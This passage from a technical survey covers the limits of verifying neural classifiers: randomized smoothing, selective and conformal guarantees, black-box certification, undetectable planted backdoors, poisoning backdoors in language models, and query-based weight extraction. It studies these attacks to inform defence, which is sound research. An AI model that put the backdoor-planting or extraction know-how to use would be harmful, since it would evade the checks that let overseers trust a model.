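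A verifier can also use fewer copies by accepting a slightly smaller radius. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) finds that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies are enough with little loss. This agrees with the earlier table, where 1,000 copies give a radius of 0.99 and 100,000 give 1.15 for images on which 1% of the copies disagree.

Cutting the number of queries to one weakens the guarantee. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict p_A directly from the image, and use a calibration set to decide how much to subtract from its predictions. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing, and the savings made up for the training after about 100,000 images. But they start from the base classifier's weights, and their guarantee holds only for a stated share of inputs from the same source as the calibration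 set, so it does not cover an attacker's input.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) does allow for attacks, but its guarantee is also an average. In the paper's ImageNet test, the guarantee was that an attack could change the label and still get the verifier's approval on at most 5% of inputs. The certificate took one query, plus 50 to choose the label, and covered 56% of images at a radius of 0.14. Ordinary smoothing covered 70% with 2,000 queries.

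### Small changes to every pixel

The theorem measures changes in L2 distance, while many attacks may change every pixel value by up to a fixed amount. If each of d pixel values changes by e, the L2 length of the change is e√d. A radius of R therefore covers such attacks only up to R/√d per value, as the survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) points out. For a photograph with 150,000 values, a radius of 1.91 protects against changes of up to 0.005 per value, or about 1.3 of the 255 brightness steps. A change of 8 steps in every value has an L2 length of about 12. Certifying that radius with 100,000 copies would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

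A different kind of noise would not solve this. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) studies a large class of noise in which every pixel value gets an independent draw from the same distribution. For all noise in this class, the largest change per value that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d.

Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images can tolerate more noise. Suppose a 56 by 56 image is enlarged to 224 by 224, so that each original pixel becomes a block of 16 similar ones. Averaging each block divides the noise by four, so the larger image remains as recognisable with four times the σ. Its L2 radius can then be four times as large, and since √d is also four times as large, the permitted change per pixel stays the same. This argument holds only if the extra pixels repeat information already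 in the smaller image.

It is less clear whether the L2 radius itself shrinks as the number of dimensions, d, grows. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues that it does, from an upper bound containing the factor 5/√d. But the bound multiplies this factor by the radius of a ball that contains a fraction of about p_A of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that radius grows in proportion to σ√d, so the √d factors cancel and the bound stays near 5σ when d is large. The L2 radius does shrink in examples from *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), where a class occupies a bounded region. There, the largest certifiable radius fell as d rose, because the noise vectors get longer and more of the noisy copies land outside a region of fixed size.

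### The label that the certificate covers

A certificate applies to g's label for x, which may differ from f's. Even if the two agree at x, f may still have adversarial examples within the radius. To benefit from the guarantee, a system must use g's label and run the noisy queries for every input. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) notes that smoothing is unsuitable where the output must match the original model's, as in physics simulations.

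If a system does use g, a certificate gives useful protection against attacks. Suppose an attacker has changed an image by a distance of less than 0.5, and the verifier certifies the changed image at a radius of 0.5. The original image then lies within the certified region, so the attack has not changed the label that g gives. But if g mislabels the original, it gives the changed image the same wrong label, and the certificate still holds.

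Certificates for wrong labels are common. In the ImageNet test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, ordinary smoothing certified 70.06% of images at a radius of 0.14, but only 56.08% of images had both a certificate and the right label. So about 14% had a certificate for a wrong label, without any attack. A verifier that accepted every certified label would accept 70% of the labels, and one in five of those would be wrong.

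A larger certified radius does not make a label right either. For every photograph, a classifier that always returns "cat" gets the largest radius that σ and the number of noisy copies allow. With 100,000 copies and σ at 0.5, that radius is 1.91. Doubling σ would double it without correcting any labels.

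## Selective classification: using labelled examples to bound errors

A verifier needs examples with known true labels to find out how often a classifier's labels are right. Selective classification uses such examples to decide which labels to accept. The idea of a classifier that can abstain dates from the 1950s. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to deep networks and guaranteed that, with high probability, the fraction of accepted labels that differ from the true labels stays below a limit the user sets.

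The method needs a confidence score κ(x) for each input and a threshold θ. The verifier accepts f(x) if κ(x) is at least θ, and otherwise returns "unknown". Geifman and El-Yaniv mostly used the highest softmax score, which the classifier returns with the label, so a verdict takes one query and no access to the weights. The guarantee doesn't require these scores to be true probabilities, but a bad score reduces coverage because the verifier has to reject many correct labels to avoid the wrong ones. If the classifier returns only labels, κ could be DEM's count of hits.

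They also tried a score that requires access to the network. They ran the network several times, switching off random neurons each time, and measured how much the top score varied. On ImageNet, with 60% of labels accepted, more than 20% of those labels were wrong using this score, compared with 10% using the softmax score.

### From counted errors to a bound

Suppose first that someone fixes θ in advance. The verifier then runs on held-out examples, which are labelled examples that played no part in training. It accepts n of them, and k of the accepted labels are wrong. If the true error rate among accepted inputs is b, the chance of k errors or fewer is

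Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n labels are wrong. This chance falls as b rises. The verifier finds the b at which it equals δ and reports that as its bound, since with any higher error rate, so few errors would occur with probability below δ. This is the Clopper–Pearson method that Cohen and colleagues use for randomized smoothing, but here it counts wrong labels instead of changed ones.

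With no errors, the sum reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ. If n is 3,000 and δ is 0.001, then

b = 1 − 0.001^(1/3000) = 0.0023

so the error rate is below 0.23% with 99.9% confidence. One error would raise the bound to 0.31%, and ten errors to 0.80%. For a bound of one in a million, the verifier would need about 6.9 million accepted examples without an error.

Usually nobody knows a good threshold in advance. Geifman and El-Yaniv sort the m held-out examples by confidence and try the middle example's confidence as the threshold. If the bound meets the target, they try a lower threshold, and if not, a higher one, halving the range each time. With 5,000 examples, this takes 13 steps. Each step is another chance for a misleadingly low error count, so they compute each bound with δ/13 in place of δ.

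This correction may be too small. Their proof treats each threshold as fixed, but after the first step, the labels determine which threshold the search tries next. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, divide δ by the number of all candidate thresholds, which is safe. The table shows what each choice costs when 3,000 of 5,000 examples pass the threshold without an error:

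| How the threshold was chosen | Value used in place of δ = 0.001 | Bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 0.001 | 0.23% |
| Search, counting the 13 steps | 0.001/13 | 0.32% |
| Search, counting all 5,000 candidates | 0.001/5,000 | 0.51% |

Another option is to fix the threshold using one set of examples before computing the bound on a fresh set.

Many practitioners use no bound and pick a threshold at which the measured error rate meets the target. Zhou and Wang simulated this with 200 labelled examples and a target of 5%. The true error rate exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials. With the Clopper–Pearson rule it never did, but the rule accepted less than 1% of inputs. With δ at 0.1, the rule needs at least 149 accepted examples with no errors to certify the 5% target, and these are hard to find among 200.

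### Results on ImageNet

Geifman and El-Yaniv chose thresholds on about 25,000 ImageNet photographs and tested them on another 25,000, with δ set to 0.001. The table shows their results for a ResNet-50. In the last row, a prediction counts as correct if the true label is among the five with the highest scores.

| Target error rate | Labels accepted | Error rate among accepted labels |
|---|---|---|
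| 2% | 26% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 49% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 65% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 87% | 19.6% |
| 2%, top five | 59% | 1.9% |

The error rate on the test photographs was below the target in every ImageNet experiment, including those with VGG16. However, the published bounds are tighter than the formula allows. For the first row, the threshold accepted about 6,530 of the photographs used to choose it, with about 105 errors. Even with the smaller correction, the formula gives a bound of about 2.3%, but the paper reports 1.99%, so the 2% figure doesn't hold with 99.9% confidence.

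The ResNet-50 labelled roughly three quarters of the photographs correctly. A perfect confidence score would rank every correct label above every wrong one, so the verifier could accept three quarters of the labels without an error. With the actual score, it could accept only 26%, at an error rate near 2%. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace such gaps to ambiguous inputs, limits of the model, poor ranking, small samples, and a remainder that includes changes in the data. They found that a common remedy, rescaling the scores so that labels with a score of 0.9 are right nine times in ten, hardly helps because it rarely changes the ranking. Scores that draw on more of the network's features, or on several models, can change it.

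When the score is weak, the rule may accept almost no inputs. Zhou and Wang tested a detector of AI-generated images whose score had an AUROC of 0.835. The Clopper–Pearson rule accepted 10% of images with an error limit of 20%, and 72% with a limit of 40%. For detectors of faulty machine sounds, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.65, it accepted almost nothing at limits up to 20%.

*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) bounds the error rate and guarantees a minimum acceptance rate at the same time. On ImageNet, its method certified strict thresholds that a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality did not. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a guarantee that holds on average over possible sets of labelled examples, instead of with probability 1 − δ. This guarantee is weaker when removing one example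 would move the threshold far.

All of these bounds limit how often the classifier's output differs from the supplied labels. If people mislabelled 1% of the examples, we can learn little from a bound of 0.23% about how often the classifier gives inputs the labels they ought to have.

### Conformal prediction: a set of labels

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, analyses the version that uses held-out examples. Suppose a classifier has three labels, cat, dog and horse, and 99 held-out photographs are available:

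1. For each photograph, record the score that the classifier gave to the true label.
2. Sort the 99 scores and find the tenth lowest. Say it is 0.20.
3. For a new photograph, return every label with a score of at least 0.20.

| New photograph | Cat | Dog | Horse | Set returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | cat |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | cat, dog |
| Third | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | cat, dog, horse |

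If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, its true label's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The set omits the true label only if that score is among the ten lowest, which happens at most 10% of the time. This proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the examples is equally likely. It holds for any classifier, but a bad one produces large sets.

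The 90% applies to all inputs together, so accepting every label that is alone in its set can give an error rate above 10%. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 photographs get one label and the rest get all three possible labels. The larger sets always contain the true label, so all 100 permitted misses could fall among the single labels, and one accepted label in five would be wrong. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) points out that selecting inputs disrupts the exchangeability on which the proof relies, and develops a method that restores it. If the aim is to accept or reject single labels, the binomial bound is more direct.

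### Guarantees for a single input

Both guarantees are averages over inputs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall. The predictions could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. A patient who wants to know how reliable the prediction is for someone like them can't learn that from the overall rate.

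Vovk proved that a guarantee for each input is useless if it must hold for every possible distribution of the data. Suppose a method promises that, at almost every input, its set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε. Then each label, right or wrong, must be in the set with probability at least 1 − ε at almost every input that has no chance of recurring exactly, such as a photograph. With three labels and a 90% guarantee, the set would contain at least 2.7 labels on average.

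To see why, suppose a method often omits the label "horse" for inputs in some region. Take a part of that region so small that the labelled examples almost certainly include nothing from it. A second world could differ only in that every input in this part is a horse. The labelled examples would almost certainly be the same in both worlds, so the method would still often omit "horse" for these inputs, even though it is now the right label. The argument works even if every input has one definite true label.

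When a verifier accepts f(x), it is in effect returning a set with one label, and when it answers "unknown", it is returning the set of all labels. Every label other than f(x) must be in the set with probability at least 1 − ε, so the verifier can accept with probability at most ε. For example, a verifier guaranteed to be 99% reliable at every input could accept at most 1% of the time.

Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved the corresponding result for predictions of a number, where the range of predicted values has to be infinitely long. Barber and colleagues then studied a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. One crude way to get this is to require 99.5% coverage overall, so that even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no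 method can do essentially better.

Estimating the probability that a label is right is no easier. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied confidence intervals for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether f(x) is right. Suppose every input is ambiguous and the label is right 90% of the time at each one. By Barber's formula, any method whose 95% intervals are valid for all distributions must then produce intervals that average at least 0.75 in length, however much data it uses.

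A verifier can offer guarantees for groups chosen in advance, because it can collect enough labelled examples from each. Vovk describes a version of conformal prediction with a separate guarantee for each true label, and Lei and Wasserman divide the inputs into regions. However, the groups can't be too numerous or too flexible. Barber and colleagues considered a guarantee for every sufficiently common group consisting of all inputs within some distance of a point. If each input has more than twice as many values as there are labelled examples, the crude method is again essentially the best possible. For photographs with 150,000 pixel values, a useful guarantee of this kind therefore needs at least about 75,000 labelled examples.

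Researchers now mostly look for useful compromises. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists guarantees for each group, for each label and for weighted averages over inputs, and describes them as ways to "partially" bypass the impossibility. The alternative is to assume something about the data, such as that label probabilities change smoothly with the input.

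### Networks that pass every test and are still unstable

Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023), in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, prove a different limit. They show that labelled data can fail to distinguish a stable network from an unstable one. Their theorem assumes that:

- there are two labels, and the network chooses between them by comparing a single output with a threshold;
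- inputs consist of d numbers between −1 and 1, and the first layer has at least 2d neurons with ReLU or similar functions;
- inputs with different labels are always at least a fixed distance apart.

In the data constructed for the proof, half of the inputs are corners of a d-dimensional cube and have label 1. The other half lie well outside the cube and have label 0. One network returns 1 exactly when an input is inside the cube or on its surface. It labels all training and test data correctly, but every corner lies on its decision boundary. Only a fraction 1/2ᵈ of the directions from a corner lead into the cube, so almost any tiny change to such an input changes its label. A second network, which uses a slightly larger cube, also makes no errors, and small changes to the inputs don't affect its labels. The two networks can have the same structure and almost identical weights, so a training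 procedure based only on errors on the data provides no basis for choosing the stable one.

In this example, a verifier could easily tell the networks apart with queries. DEM or PROVERO would reject the first network's label at a corner almost immediately, because nearly every random neighbour has the other label.

The last part of the theorem is harder to avoid. Bastounis and colleagues move a few of the corners outwards, onto the second network's boundary. If no moved corner appears among the labelled examples, the network is stable at all of them but may be unstable at a future input. With d = 20 and one moved corner, each input has about a one in 2.1 million chance of being that corner, so a set of 10,000 examples would miss it 99.5% of the time. They conclude that the number of examples on which one would need to certify the network grows exponentially with d.

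This doesn't contradict the binomial bound. The network labels the moved corners correctly, so its error rate is still zero. Even if they counted as failures, the bound would allow for rare failures that the sample missed. The theorem rules out a guarantee that no future input will be unstable. Because its distributions are artificial, it doesn't show how often real data behave this way.

### When the data change

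All guarantees based on labelled examples assume that future inputs come from the same source as the examples. Zhou and Wang measured the effect of violating this assumption by simulating six groups of data that differed in how common and how detectable errors were. With δ at 0.1, a valid bound should fail in at most 10% of trials. The Clopper–Pearson rule failed in at most 1% when all six groups appeared in both the labelled examples and the test data. It failed in 11% to 30%, depending on the error limit, when the test data came from three groups absent from the labelled examples.

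On real data, failures came from a few difficult groups. In each trial of the image detector, thresholds were chosen using images from four generators and tested on images from three others. With an error limit of 20%, the rule never failed when the test set included at most one of the three hardest generators. It failed in 21% of trials with two of them and in every trial with all three.

As a remedy, they computed a separate threshold for each known group and used the strictest. In the simulation with a 10% limit, this reduced failures from 27% of trials to 1%, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. The method also gives no guarantee for unseen groups. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on laser-based object detection, notes that separate guarantees become uninformative for groups with few examples.

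Large models trained on images and text have the same weakness. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) calibrated conformal prediction for one such model, CLIP, on ImageNet photographs and tested it on sketches. The prediction sets contained the true label for 86% of sketches overall, but for none in the worst class. Accepting only sets of five labels or fewer kept 47% of the sketches, and 88% of those sets contained the true label. Calibrating on labelled sketches instead gave 91% overall and 75% for the worst class.

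If the mix of inputs changes but each input keeps its true label, the verifier can reweight the examples. Suppose night-time photographs make up 1% of the accepted examples but half of the photographs in use. Each night-time example then counts 50 times as much. But 3,000 accepted examples would include only about 30 taken at night, and even if all 30 labels were right, the error rate at night could be as high as 21% at 99.9% confidence. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) uses reweighting to extend its guarantee to changed data, and warns that large weights may require larger samples. In practice the weights have to be estimated, and the paper leaves a full guarantee for that case as an open problem.

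*Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes that any guarantee that covers arbitrary changes in the data must either assume some structure in the data or allow the system to abstain. It describes one line of work in which the system abstains on individual inputs, and another in which it rejects the whole set of new data if that set looks too different.

An attacker can also change the distribution. Attacks such as PGD often raise the softmax score, so a threshold on that score would tend to accept attacked images first.

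### An accept-or-defer verifier without a proved bound

*Explanation-Based Runtime Verification for Trustworthy ML-driven Optical Networks* (Ayoub, Natalino and colleagues, July 2026) presents a verifier that checks the reasons for a classifier's decision. The classifier, which is a combination of decision trees and not a neural network, predicts whether a planned route through an optical fibre network will have acceptable signal quality. The more serious mistake is to approve a bad route.

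The verifier accepts most decisions automatically and examines only the most uncertain ones, between 0.5% and 5% of the total. For each of these, it uses SHAP, a standard method that estimates how much each input feature pushed the classifier towards its decision. It accepts the decision if two conditions hold:

- The four most influential features, taken together, support the decision.
- At least one influential feature is physically relevant, such as the length of the route, and none of these features pushes the wrong way. A very long route, for example, should not count in favour of good signal quality.

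Otherwise, it defers to a person or a cautious default. Ayoub and colleagues compared this with deferring every uncertain decision, using two public datasets. These are the results when the verifier examined the most uncertain 5%:

| | Fall in rate of bad routes approved | Loss of automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset, checking reasons | 90% | 0.9% |
| First dataset, deferring all | 87% | 6.5% |
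| Second dataset, checking reasons | 81% | 1.8% |
| Second dataset, deferring all | 79% | 5.1% |

Checking reasons kept many decisions automated that the simpler rule would have deferred. It cannot have caught more bad approvals than the simpler rule, since it defers only some of the decisions that rule defers. Its rate of bad approvals is lower because more correctly rejected routes remain among the decisions counted. It did not reduce the opposite mistake, rejecting a good route, which the simpler rule almost eliminated.

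These are measured rates, and Ayoub and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. They prove no bound on the error rate among accepted decisions. They could add one without changing the verifier by running the finished verifier on labelled routes that they had not used to design it and counting the wrong decisions it accepted. The binomial bound would then apply, because it holds for any rule fixed in advance.

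## What queries alone cannot rule out

DEM and PROVERO use only a classifier's answers to queries, and neither can guarantee that every input in a perturbation region gets the same label, however many queries it makes. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) studies when a finite number of queries is enough to determine whether all the labels match, which depends on what is known about the classifier beforehand.

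In this setting, a company supplies a classifier and a third party, the certifier, tests it on behalf of a user. The certifier has a sample of the user's own data and can submit any input to the classifier, but sees only the labels it returns. It has to estimate the robust error rate, which is the share of inputs x for which some input in x's perturbation region receives a label other than x's true label. An input x counts towards this rate if the classifier mislabels x itself, or if x lies in the classifier's margin, meaning that another input in the region gets a different label from x. The certifier can check whether x is mislabelled with one query and the true label. Whether x lies in the margin depends only on the classifier's own labels, but is harder to determine.

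### Certifiers and witness sets

The formal definition concerns a class of classifiers, H. The certifier knows H but not which member of H it is testing. H is certifiable if a single procedure works for every classifier in H and every distribution of inputs. For any tolerance ε and error probability δ, the procedure must use at most a fixed number of sample inputs and a fixed number of queries, and must estimate the robust error rate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

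One certifiable class consists of classifiers that divide the plane with a straight line and give one label to each side. The perturbation region around an input x contains the points whose horizontal and vertical distances from x add up to at most 1, which makes it a diamond. If x and the four corners all get the same label, they lie on the same side of the line, and so does the rest of the diamond. If any corner gets a different label from x, x is in the margin. Five queries are therefore enough to determine whether an input is in the margin. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,060 labelled inputs and 5,300 queries are enough to estimate the robust error rate to within 5 percentage points with 99% confidence.

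Ashtiani and colleagues call a set of points w(x) a witness set for x if the labels on its points determine, for every classifier in H, whether x is in the margin. They prove that a finite witness set exists when classifiers in H can cut only finitely many smallest pieces out of the region, because one query in each piece is then enough. When the classifiers are straight lines and the region is a diamond, the smallest pieces are at the corners.

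If the region is a disc, no finite number of queries is enough. For any finite set of queried points, some straight decision boundary just outside the disc can move just inside it without changing any of the answers. Ashtiani and colleagues therefore define a tolerant certifier, which may either certify the disc or refuse to if the label changes only between radius 1 and radius 1 + γ. It is then enough to query the corners of a regular polygon that fits between the two circles. The polygon needs 23 corners when γ is 1% and 223 when γ is 0.01%.

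Tolerance does not help with another class, in which each classifier gives label 1 to a single point p and label 0 to every other point. Unless the certifier queries p, every answer is 0, and it cannot tell whether p is inside the disc or far beyond the larger circle, however many queries it makes.

### The unqueried region

Neural networks can behave like the single-point class. Suppose a verifier has submitted q inputs to a network f and is ready to accept. Choose a point z in the perturbation region that the verifier did not query. Measure distance by adding up the changes in all d input values, and choose r smaller than the distance from z to the nearest query. Then define

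b(x) = ReLU(1 − (|x₁ − z₁| + … + |x_d − z_d|)/r)

This function is 1 at z, falls to 0 at distance r, and stays 0 beyond that. A ReLU network can compute it exactly, since |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u). The absolute values take 2d neurons and b itself takes one more, so 6,145 neurons are enough for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values.

We can now build a second network, f′, by adding M·b(x) to the score of some other label, with M large enough to give that label the highest score at z. The network f′ returns the same scores as f on all q queries. A verifier that uses only the answers to these queries must give both networks the same verdict, so if it accepts f, it also accepts f′, whose label changes inside the region. The same argument applies to correctness, because f′ can be wrong at z even if f is right everywhere.

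There are finitely many digital images, so a verifier could in principle query them all. But if each of an image's 3,072 values may change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, the region contains up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, images.

Choosing the queries at random does not get round the problem. Let v be the probability that one random query lands where f and f′ differ. The chance that at least one of q independent queries does so is

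1 − (1 − v)^q ≤ qv

If v is one in a billion and q is 100,000, the probability that any query gets different answers from the two networks is at most one in 10,000. Otherwise, the verifier receives the same answers from both. So if it wrongly accepts f′ with probability at most δ, it accepts f with probability at most δ + qv.

The same limit applies to a verifier that chooses each query based on earlier answers. If the perturbation region is divided into N separate pieces, the q queries can land in at most q of them. At least one piece therefore receives a query with probability at most q/N, and f′ can differ from f there. With real-valued inputs, N can be arbitrarily large, so a verifier that is sound up to an error probability of δ accepts even a perfectly robust network with probability at most δ. PROVERO avoids this limit because it guarantees only that violations are rare, so accepting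 f′ is correct if v is below its threshold.

The argument works only if f′ could be the network under test. Restricting the network to the class of straight lines ruled out f′, which is why five queries were enough in that case. A verifier can therefore make progress if it has outside knowledge that excludes f′.

### What a smoothness bound buys

When r is small and M is large, the scores of f′ change very steeply near z, so a limit on how fast scores can change excludes f′. In the earlier example, the Lipschitz constant is 3 and the top score leads by 0.6, so no move smaller than 0.1 can change the label, with distance measured as the largest change to any single input value. One query at the centre is therefore enough to verify the label throughout a region with a radius just under 0.1.

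If the radius is just under 0.2, the verifier can split the range of each input value in half. This divides the region into cells with a radius just under 0.1, and the verifier queries the centre of each. If all the centres have the same label with a lead of at least 0.6, the label is constant throughout the region. The method is sound, but the number of cells is 2^d:

| Input values | Cells at half the width | Cells at a quarter of the width |
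|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 784 (an MNIST digit) | about 10²³⁶ | about 10⁴⁷² |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | about 10⁹²⁵ | about 10¹⁸⁵⁰ |

Arranging the queries better would not reduce these numbers if the lead is only 0.6 at each point. The region has 2^d corners, any two of which are almost 0.4 apart. A query settles the label only at points less than 0.1 away, so each corner needs its own query.

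Queries cannot supply the smoothness bound either, since f′ gives the same answers as f and violates it.

Randomized smoothing avoids both difficulties because its theorem concerns the smoothed classifier g, and the noise guarantees g's smoothness bound for any f. If f and f′ differ only in a region where a noisy copy of x lands with probability v, replacing f with f′ changes the probability of each label under noise by at most v. When v is one in a billion, this can change g's label at x only if the vote was almost exactly tied. An exception large enough to change g's label at x would affect many of the noisy copies, so the verifier would see it. But the certificate covers only g, and f′ still gives the wrong label at z.

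### Exceptions that no efficient test can find

A verifier that can't prove there are no violations can still search for one. Głuch and Urbanke studied how many queries such a search takes in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020). Their attacker knows the task, the true labels and the training method, but not the training data. They count the queries this attacker needs to cause, say, half as many errors as one who knows the network completely. They prove that, for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example on a simple two-dimensional task, causing some fixed fraction of the full-knowledge attacker's errors takes a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples.

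That attacker has unlimited computing time. Real verifiers do not, and a dishonest trainer can exploit this. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. They prove that if one-way functions exist, then for every training method there is a way to produce an altered classifier and a secret key such that:

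- anyone with the key can take any input and change it slightly so that the classifier gives it a different label;
- no efficient test that only queries the classifier can distinguish it from one that the firm trained honestly.

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but digital signatures and much of modern cryptography depend on them. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

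This result goes well beyond the argument about the unqueried region. In that argument, f′ may have only one tiny exception, which a verifier might find by luck. Here, every input has an exception close to it, yet without the key it is infeasible to find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. The altered classifier therefore has practically the same accuracy on ordinary data. An error bound from labelled examples would still be correct for such data, and PROVERO would correctly report that random changes rarely alter the label, but neither would protect the bank from a customer who had bought the key.

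A second theorem covers white-box tests, which the first does not, but only for particular kinds of network. The main case is random Fourier features, a method that produces a network with one hidden layer, keeps the first set of weights random and trains only the last set. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can detect the alteration, even with all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, or regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption. They prove a similar result, under a different assumption, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of random weights. They describe these results as a proof of concept. The theorems do not extend to deep networks trained in the usual way, and a white-box verifier with much more time might still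 succeed.

Smoothing offers partial protection, because its guarantee holds whoever built the classifier. But Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a trainer who knows how much noise the user will add can plant exceptions that need a larger change to the input than the guarantee covers. According to *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), a trainer can also target one input by making the network mislabel everything around it. The smoothed classifier then mislabels that input too, and overall accuracy barely changes.

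### Removing exceptions without finding them

The 2024 paper also describes a defence that does not require detecting anything, based on a 1980s technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P is meant to add and subtract whole numbers modulo n, where results wrap around at n as hours do on a clock, but gives wrong answers on a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P to add the two results, which cancels u. Each of the three calls has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if P always gets x + y wrong when given x and y directly.

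The defence works because it replaces a query the attacker may have chosen with random queries the attacker could not foresee. Smoothing also uses random queries, but they are all close to x, where a dishonest trainer may have corrupted every output. Goldwasser and colleagues query the classifier at points that each look like a random draw from the whole population. They need only black-box access and assume nothing about the classifier that they cannot check directly.

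However, this method requires strong assumptions about the true labels. The classifier's task needs a rule like the one for addition, which connects the answer for x and y to answers for unrelated numbers. The proofs cover numerical labels that are close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs, and yes-or-no labels with a simple mathematical structure, such as those that depend on only a few of the inputs. Nobody knows such a rule for working out whether one photograph shows a dog from the labels of unrelated photographs. Even with such a rule, any single corrected label can still be wrong. The guarantee is only that the corrected labels are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the original classifier contained planted exceptions.

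Some planted exceptions cannot have cryptographic protection. In many known attacks, the attacker adds misleading examples to the training data, and the network learns the rule for what triggers the exception only from the labels of these examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct such a rule. If training on those examples was enough to teach the network the rule, the defender can run the same training and get a copy of it. A rule too complex for anyone to learn from examples could not have been planted this way.

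Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. In every setting, either the attack failed or the defender could reconstruct the rule. But the defender must first have examples that trigger the exception, and reading the weights may not provide them. The proof also does not cover the 2022 attacks, in which the trainer tampers with the weights or with the random numbers used in training.

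### Recovering the weights through queries

One possible way around these limits is to recover the weights from queries, which would give the verifier white-box access. This is sometimes possible because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each neuron is either on, passing its value forward, or off, returning zero. As long as no neuron switches, the scores change linearly with the input. When a neuron switches, the slope changes abruptly. By finding many places where the same neuron switches, an attacker can work out that neuron's weights up to a common sign and scale. A further step determines the sign, and the attacker then moves on to the next layer.

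Recovering a classifier's weights can be quick if it returns its scores. In 2020, researchers recovered an MNIST network with 100,000 weights in about 3 million queries and less than an hour. But *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that this approach and its successors could not in practice get past the third layer. The paper's own method recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight layers of eight neurons. The copy's output was within 0.036% of the original's on 73% of the input space. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any numbers as input, and receives unrounded scores calculated with 64-bit precision.

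Recovery from labels alone is much harder because the attacker can't see the slope of the scores, only the boundary where the label changes, which bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. In 2025, cryptographers published a method and said the work it required grew only polynomially with the size of the network. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, showed that this is not always true. Some neurons in trained networks almost never switch, and the number of queries needed to find an input that switches them grows exponentially with the network's depth. Neurons that are always on cause the most trouble because they affect every later layer. The researchers found a way to recover the combined effect of these neurons from the next layer, but the resulting copy is accurate only while those neurons stay on.

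*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) describes the first complete recovery of trained deep networks from labels alone. The attack targeted four small networks with 16 neurons in each hidden layer. Two classify MNIST digits, and two classify pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The last column shows how often the copy and the original gave the same label to 100,000 random inputs.

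| Network | Hidden neurons | Queries | Neurons not recovered | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four hidden layers | 64 | 5.3 billion | 0 | 98.477% |
| MNIST, six hidden layers | 96 | 106 billion | 3 | 99.948% |
| Fashion-MNIST, four hidden layers | 64 | 5.3 billion | 0 | 100.000% |
| Fashion-MNIST, six hidden layers | 96 | 106 billion | 1 | 99.744% |

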